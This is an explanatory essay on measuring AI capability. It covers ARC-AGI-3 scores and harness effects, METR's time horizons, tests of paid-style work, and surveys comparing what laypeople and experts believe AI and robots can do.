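(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 6.25%) ÷ 15 = 11.25%

A player can finish three of five levels and still score only 11%, while a player that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as a human scores 25%. The total score alone doesn't show whether a player finished the levels slowly or failed many of them.

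The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is easy to misread. It means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it, so most of the others could have failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in making the human standard look lower, but the rules for selecting games allow an average well below 100%.

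The action count also excludes everything that happens between moves, so a model can write pages of reasoning before each action without lowering its score. People could also think for as long as they liked within their session, but they didn't have the same resources.

### From under 1% to human efficiency in six months

The foundation tests every model with the same minimal harness, which it now calls the Standard harness. In September it began publishing a second result, obtained with a harness that uses each developer's own memory features.

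| When | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

A model would get the launch score of 0.50% by finishing only the first level of about four of the 55 games at human efficiency. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that the foundation released that month. They are less certain than the September figures, which the foundation published itself.

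The two harnesses differ mainly in what information they retain for the model. OpenAI investigated this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring far below what the company expected from its other results. OpenAI's models produce hidden reasoning before they answer. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so the model had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

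OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other replaced the oldest material with a summary instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Because the model had not changed, part of the earlier failure was due to the harness, as with Tetris.

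The effect on GPT-6 Astra was even clearer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness at its highest reasoning setting, and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and the reasoning setting at "none". A run with the adapter that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, less than the roughly $26,100 for the 62.7% run.

The right score to use depends on the question. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, so it is the fairer way to rank them. The foundation also believes a truly general system should be able to keep adequate notes without special help. The adapter is closer to how customers use the model. It is arguably also closer to how people played, because human testers had no special tools but could remember their plans from one key press to the next.

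Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW's own first report had. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement for a few weeks.

With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The foundation found that once a leading model has worked out how a game behaves, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected action counts to still distinguish people from machines after machines could finish the games. Astra wrote its notes in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

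A system can be efficient in actions and still be expensive to run. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### An example that aged in four months

In May 2026, two psychologists used ARC-AGI-3 to explain the limits of AI to general readers in an essay for The Conversation, which Stuff republished. They asked why systems that write polished essays struggle with "these simple Tetris-shaped puzzles", when humans scored 100% and the best AI under 1%. The games are made of coloured squares but otherwise have little in common with Tetris.

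In their essay, the psychologists suggested thinking of AI agents as "button-pushing explorers", which act, see what changes and adjust. They wrote that people can often infer how something new works from a few observations, while these systems have to try many actions first. In July, twelve weeks after the date the essay gives for the results, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. By early September, Astra was finishing most levels in fewer actions than the typical successful person.

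The essay's figures were accurate for AI when it appeared, but it wrongly attributed a low score to a permanent feature of how such systems work. That explanation was based on programs that learned Atari games by reinforcement learning. A language model playing ARC-AGI-3 receives no reward that changes it during the game, and according to OpenAI it can't see its score. It can instead learn the game by reading its notes and reasoning about them. The psychologists' advice to ask what shaped a system's behaviour is still sensible, because here the harness helps shape it.

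### What the games leave out

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, made a more precise claim in a statement on the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, writing that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

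The foundation said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it still says so. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the same action always has the same effect, and every game has a defined way to win. Much ordinary work has neither property. A manager trying to improve a failing shop must decide what counts as improvement, and may never learn whether a different plan would have worked better.

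It is also uncertain how much the early scores measured reasoning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than AI, which suggests that models had been having trouble with the spatial layout at least as much as with discovering rules. Some of the original puzzles are spatial by nature, so the text games are not exact copies, and part of the difficulty they removed may have been reasoning about space.

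The foundation disagrees that reading the grid was the problem. It cites a version of one public game in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed for games of this kind. So the model could read that game well enough to win once it had the right strategy, but this doesn't show whether perception was a problem in other games. In one of them, the model scored 0.0% with and without the same harness.

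BuilderBench tests learning by experiment in a less artificial setting. An AI agent controls a simulated robot arm and has to build a given structure from blocks. In one task, three blocks must form a T. Two blocks side by side on top of a third will fall off, but they stay up if the lower block is turned by 45 degrees. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 failed at this task in three rounds. It kept trying to balance the blocks in the obvious position and never turned the lower one.

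In another task, two blocks had to end up in mid-air, which required the arm to hold both at once. The agent guessed that there was an invisible platform, although a block had already fallen through the place where it would have been. Ghugare and colleagues conclude that the agents choose whatever they think will work immediately and rarely do anything just to learn from it. The agents used some of the strongest models of March 2026, one of which scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 that month. Given what happened to that benchmark by September, these findings are poor evidence about later models.

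### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers establish how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. This length refers to human working time, and the model may finish much faster.

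The time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability and 27 minutes at 80%. A headline about the first figure could lead readers to think they can hand over half a day's work, even though the model would fail at about half of tasks that long.

The curve has a standard shape, so these two points are enough to estimate the rest of it. If t is the time a person needs, in minutes, the chance of success is about

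1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ 289)^0.58)

Here 289 minutes is the 50% horizon, and the exponent 0.58 follows from the 80% figure. For a task that takes a person an hour, the formula gives a 71% chance of success. The horizon falls to about seven minutes at 90% reliability and about seven seconds at 99%. Nobody should take the last figure literally, because it is an extrapolation. Tests like these couldn't confirm it, because if just one task in 50 is broken in the way the SWE-bench audits found, even a flawless model can't score 99%.

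METR has also qualified its recent measurements. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set of tasks, put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. Two months later, a correction to the method lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

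The method tests whether a model can keep track of its work and recover from errors over a long task, which a list of puzzles does not. But a time horizon of several hours applies to tasks like those in the test, which have clear goals and are mostly marked automatically, so it doesn't mean that the model can do several hours of any job.

### Tests closer to paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on the kinds of projects that companies pay freelancers to do. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result, because a client usually wants a finished job and a file that is nearly right may be worthless.

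Other tests give credit for part of a job, and this can change which model looks better. For example, if every assignment has 20 equally weighted requirements, model A might always meet 19 of them, while model B meets all 20 in half of its assignments and 16 in the rest. With partial credit, A scores 95% and B scores 90%, but if only complete assignments count, A scores 0% and B scores 50%.

| | Partial credit | Fully completed assignments |
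|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 0% |
| Model B | 90% | 50% |

Model A may save more time if an experienced colleague will check and finish the work, but only model B is useful without one. The two measures differed in a similar way for the RoboChallenge robot that never finished shelving its books.

In AA-AnalystAgent, a recent test of office work, a model answers questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's public health programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra met the strict standard of answering correctly on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions, according to OpenAI's own figures from November 2026, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

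The model's score on a single attempt must have been higher, because a question counts here only if the model got it right all five times. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the single-attempt score would be about 91%, since 0.91^5 is roughly 0.625. Real questions vary in difficulty, so it was probably somewhere between 62.5% and 91%. The same model can therefore appear right nine times in ten or six times in ten, depending on which score is reported. The lower figure is more useful to someone who needs the same answer every time.

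One test of legal work gives a document zero on its main measure if it contains a serious factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI says Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. Without the pass rates, readers can't tell much about whether a lawyer could rely on either model, because "twice as often" could mean 4% compared with 2% or 80% compared with 40%.

A third test, Agents' Last Exam, gives partial credit for tasks with several steps. Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the organisers excluded nine in which a fallback model had done some of the work. Those nine tasks are 7% of the test, so they could explain much of the difference.

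### What each method captures and misses

| Method | What it captures well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Whether a change to real code passes its tests | Whether the model remembered the answer, and whether maintainers would want the change |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning an unfamiliar game in few actions | Unclear goals, unpredictable surroundings and the cost of thinking |
| METR's time horizon | How success falls as tasks get longer | Very long tasks, and work that is hard to mark automatically |
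| Assignments marked as a client would | Whether the work is usable as it stands | Why a model failed, and how close it came |

Researchers can also check whether different methods give similar results. Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, tested eight language models on two large sets of questions and on several word games, including *Taboo* and *Wordle*. Two large models from different companies scored about equally well on the questions but very differently in some of the games, a difference that the question scores alone would not have shown.

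The researchers then gave the models tests of particular mental abilities. Models with better logical and causal reasoning did better on both the questions and the games, whereas working memory was clearly related only to performance on the games. Because only eight models were tested, some of these relationships could be due to chance. All eight were small or medium-sized by today's standards and had to answer without first writing out their reasoning.

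Momentè and colleagues recommend combining all three kinds of test but urge caution with the tests of mental abilities. Many of these are based on tests that psychologists designed for people, and a task that depends on working memory in a person may depend on something else in a machine.

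## Whether laypeople overestimate or underestimate machines

Measuring the perception gap requires comparing test results with what people believe machines can do. Many surveys that seem to measure this belief instead ask people to predict the future or to say whether they would rely on a machine. Someone may think that chatbots rarely make mistakes today, expect little progress over the next decade and still refuse to let one do their taxes. Tests of today's chatbots can check only the belief about mistakes.

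### Beliefs about what AI can do now

Most American adults know roughly what a chatbot is for. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 adults. Although 42% had never used a chatbot, 86% correctly answered that chatbots write text and answer questions. Another 5% thought chatbots mainly played video games, 5% that they controlled robots and 4% that they managed spreadsheets. A respondent could answer this question correctly and still badly misjudge how well chatbots write text and answer questions.

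Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of these, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. But "sometimes" could mean one answer in five or one in a hundred, and the researchers did not compare the replies with any measured error rate, so the survey doesn't show whether people overestimate or underestimate AI's accuracy.

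People who were very familiar with generative AI were more likely than people who didn't know it both to trust its results highly (2.3 times the odds) and to say that it often makes mistakes (2.6 times the odds). These views are compatible, since a tool that often fails at one job can be reliable at another.

In two polls from early 2026, most respondents were confident that they could recognise AI-generated material. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* puts the share at 60% of 1,004 registered voters. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that 56% of 1,397 adults in a Quinnipiac University poll were confident that they could recognise AI-generated video, a figure it calls "downright comical". People who overrate this skill underestimate how well AI can imitate real footage or human writing. Both figures are self-assessments,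 so only a test with real and AI-generated material could show whether they are too high.

Experiments that compare beliefs with results have found errors in both directions. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants guessed ChatGPT's average score in mathematics almost exactly, but overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted how language models would make decisions about waiting, risk and sharing money. Those who agreed that AI makes similar decisions to humans had errors about 8% smaller when predicting GPT-4o's choices. Treating a machine like a person can therefore improve predictions of its choices, but the experiment did not test predictions of its skill.

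People's beliefs can also go out of date. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of American adults did not use chatbots in February 2026. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2023 and gave up may still expect the mistakes it made then, and so underestimate current models, even if their judgment was accurate at the time.

### Forecasts of AI progress

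The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions about AI. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey asked about METR's 80% time horizon. This is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that a model completes four times out of five. The table shows each group's median answers.

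| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year the horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |

When the survey began, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months left. All three groups therefore probably underestimated progress in 2026. Their long-range forecasts can't be checked yet.

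The public's two answers are hard to reconcile. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3 hours in December would be a doubling in about eight months. Getting from 3 hours to 8 hours by the end of 2037 would then take 11 years, or one doubling roughly every eight years:

11 ÷ log₂(8 ÷ 3) ≈ 7.8

The answers don't fit linear growth either. If the horizon gained 1.5 hours every eight months, it would reach 8 hours in early 2029. These are medians from separate questions, so perhaps few individuals gave both answers, but the group as a whole expected fast progress to slow abruptly.

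The experts' forecasts are also an imperfect standard. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. One such surprise is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with an 8.6% chance should happen about once in 12 times. But experts disagree with one another a great deal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

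The public also gave lower forecasts than the experts on other questions. Driverless cars made 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. In an earlier round that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes, experts predicted that this share would reach 20% by the end of 2030, and the public predicted 12%. Experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of work hours by 2030, and the public expected 10%. These forecasts depend on prices, laws and habits as well as on what machines can do.

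Many people seem to have noticed that their expectations were too low. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% said that AI was developing faster than they had expected (Newsmax, *Quinnipiac Poll*, 2026). Their answers depend on remembering what they used to expect, and a person may give the same answer after reading a lot of alarming news.

The public may expect AI to change the economy more, and sooner, than it will. In the Fox News poll, 53% of voters thought AI would change the way people live "a lot" in the next few years. Brooks argues that people hear about a new research result and think it will change everything, but that the technologies that reshaped the world economy each took more than 50 years of large-scale use to do so. If he is right about AI, people can underestimate how quickly models improve while overestimating how quickly those improvements will affect their lives.

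### Pew's comparison of the public and experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of laypeople and specialists. It reports Pew Research Center surveys that covered 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024, according to *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026). Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. People often take this comparison as evidence that the public thinks little of AI.

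That question is about benefit and harm, and a person may expect harm because they think AI will be powerful. The answers about jobs are slightly closer to measuring beliefs about ability. WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts* reports that both groups considered cashiers the easiest to replace. Experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, while the public saw a bigger threat to teachers, musicians and doctors. So the public expected less of machines than the experts did in one physical job, and more in several jobs that involve knowledge or creativity. But these answers may not reflect beliefs about ability alone, because people may expect a school to replace its teachers with machines that teach worse but cost less.

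The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question about AI's effect over 20 years, and 42% of its public panel expected a positive one, compared with 17% in Pew's survey. The panel consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the American population. Weighting can correct for age or education but probably not for an unusual interest in the subject. Public opinion of AI does not seem to have improved in the meantime, because the share of people in the Quinnipiac poll who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% in 2025 to 55% in 2026. The panel may therefore think more highly of AI than most Americans do, and a more typical sample might have predicted even slower progress.

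### Willingness to rely on AI

People may decline to use a machine even if they accept that it is better than a person. Newsmax reports that when Quinnipiac asked respondents to suppose that AI could outperform humans at reading medical scans, 81% still preferred a combination of human and AI to AI alone. Because respondents were asked to assume the AI was better, their answers can't be evidence that they underestimate it.

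Caution about using a machine depends on how much harm its mistakes would do. If a machine saves someone one hour whenever it does a job correctly and loses them 19 hours whenever it gets the job wrong, they gain on average only when it succeeds more than 95% of the time. A person who correctly judges its success rate to be 90% should turn it down. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026), based on a survey of 2,500 adults, fits this reasoning. Respondents were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, and less comfortable with it diagnosing illness, doing their taxes or driving their taxi.

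Conversely, people use tools they don't fully trust. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% used AI to research topics, but only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time. About three-quarters of those who answered Kelley and colleagues' question about checking AI's output said they did so at least some of the time. A person who checks the answers can benefit from a tool that is often wrong, if checking takes less time than doing the work.

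### What people expect of robots

Most surveys about AI are about software. When Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 American adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. The Forecasting Research Institute has also run a survey on robotics, but it collects forecasts rather than beliefs about current abilities. There is little evidence about what laypeople think robots can do today, and much of it comes from small laboratory studies.

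In *Believing in BERT* (2016), people worked with three versions of a robot and then chose which they would work with again. Of the 21 participants whose data the researchers used, 20 thought the robot could recognise speech, but only eight thought they could have a conversation with it. A person who understands speech can normally hold a conversation, so most participants did not simply judge the robot as they would a person. Of the ten participants who had never encountered a robot at work or at home, six chose the most communicative version and four chose the most efficient. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance.

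A robot's appearance also affects what people expect of it. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) discusses the "perceptual belief problem", a mismatch between what a robot can perceive and understand and what people think it can. It suggests that robots that look very human might explain their actions in less humanlike terms, so that people don't overestimate them.

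Expectations probably change as people gain experience, but researchers often don't record them at the start. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) recommends asking participants what they expect before an experiment begins. Without that record, researchers may not know whether a disappointed participant had unrealistic hopes or met an unusually bad robot.

The RoboColosseum results would make a direct test fairly easy, because the robot arms did far better on tasks they had trained on than on unfamiliar ones. Researchers could show people a film of a pair of arms sweeping with a dustpan and brush, then ask them to guess the success rate on each kind of task. Someone who guessed 90% for both would be nearly right about the familiar tasks and far too high about the unfamiliar ones, a difference that a single question about the robot's overall ability would not reveal.

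### Misplaced trust in robots and cars

In 2016, Paul Robinette and his colleagues reported the best-known experiment on excessive trust in a robot, which took place at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A robot led each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room, but guided half of them badly, for example by going into the wrong room first. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, and all 26 volunteers followed it rather than leaving through the marked door they had come in by. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come.

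These volunteers relied on the robot too much, but their reasons are less clear. They may have thought that the robot, or whoever installed it, knew the building. Some may have suspected that the fire was staged and followed the robot because the experiment seemed to require it. Nobody asked them beforehand how often they expected the robot to find a safe exit, so the experiment measured whether they would follow it but not how capable they thought it was.

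A product's name can also mislead people. In 2019 the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, published a survey of 2,005 drivers about five driver-assistance systems. The drivers were told the systems' names but not which companies made them. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Tesla's Autopilot required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so nearly half of those asked about it overestimated it.

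One of the other names was Super Cruise, General Motors' system for hands-free driving on certain motorways as long as the driver watches the road. At least two-thirds of the people asked about it did not think it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. Some may have been cautious, but a name can evidently make people expect too little of a system as well as too much.

Some of the boldest expectations of robots come from executives. Elon Musk has said that Tesla could be making a million Optimus robots a year by 2030, Jacobs reports, while analysts at FEV Consulting expect about a million humanoids to be working worldwide by 2035. Agility Robotics, whose robots already work in warehouses, has deployed hundreds of them. A layperson who expects a robot butler within a few years may have generalised from a film of a dancing robot or may have believed an executive. Surveys would need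 to ask about both to tell which matters more.

### The AI effect

People can also stop treating a problem as a sign of intelligence once a machine has solved it, which researchers call the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler expressed it by defining intelligence as whatever machines have not done yet.

Chess is the standard example. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might be bored with chess and prefer to discuss poetry. Programs later became able to beat anyone at chess but could do nothing else. Hofstadter concluded that chess required less thought than he had believed.

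This conclusion was reasonable because he had made a definite claim about what chess requires, and the programs' success had disproved it. The AI effect is harder to defend in someone who never says what would count as intelligence and dismisses each success after it happens. Even that person may be right about what the machine can do, since someone can deny that a chess program is intelligent and still correctly expect to lose to it. They underestimate the program only if they expect it to fail at something it can do.

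Beliefs about consciousness could lead to such underestimates. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience (the ability to perceive and feel from its own point of view) to work as a therapist or judge or to write a complex book. No more than half of the researchers thought this about any task on the list. The median estimate of the chance that AI already had subjective experience was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers.

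Anyone who holds both of the public's majority views, that writing a complex book requires feelings and that current AI has none, should expect current AI to fail at writing one. If a model then writes a good one, that person must either credit it with feelings or decide that writing books never required them. The second choice is an example of the AI effect, and it may be correct.

Vague questions make it hard to measure whether laypeople overestimate or underestimate machines. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who work with AI whether AI can generate art, be creative or think. Two people who expect the same pictures from a model could disagree about whether those pictures are art. Researchers could check the answers if they instead asked whether buyers would choose the model's picture over a painter's.

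### Whether clumsy robots show that AI is weak

Some people take a robot that drops a can as evidence that AI in general is not very capable. The main objection is that robots' poor sense of touch and shortage of training data have little to do with reasoning and don't prevent a language model from writing a program or a proof.

How much a clumsy robot should change someone's mind depends on how surprising it would be if AI reasoned well. Suppose a person starts with a 50% belief that AI is good at reasoning. They think there is a 95% chance that robots would still be clumsy in 2026 if AI reasoned badly, and an 85% chance if it reasoned well. Seeing a clumsy robot should then lower their belief only slightly:

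0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.95) ≈ 47%

The best reply is that 85% is too high an estimate of the chance that robots would still be clumsy despite strong reasoning. Handling unfamiliar objects requires predicting what will happen when the robot pushes, lifts or tilts them, which is reasoning about cause and effect. A system that was good at this should be able to guide even a poor robot through many household tasks. If the chance were only 30%, seeing clumsy robots would lower the belief that the reasoning is strong from 50% to 24%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far good reasoning can make up for poor touch and little practice.

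RoboColosseum offers some support for each side. People controlling a humanoid remotely could do tasks that no model could do with the same robot, but they brought a lifetime of practice in hand-eye coordination as well as their reasoning. The best general-purpose language models did better on average than specialised robot models, but they still usually failed to finish. Reasoning seems to help with handling objects, but it does not seem to be enough on its own.

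A clumsy robot is weak evidence about an AI's ability in mathematics or programming, which researchers can test directly. It is better evidence about physical reasoning, though researchers can use simulations to test planning separately from touch. Claude Opus 4.6's attempts to balance blocks in BuilderBench, for example, failed because of poor planning, and a later model could succeed without better robot hands.
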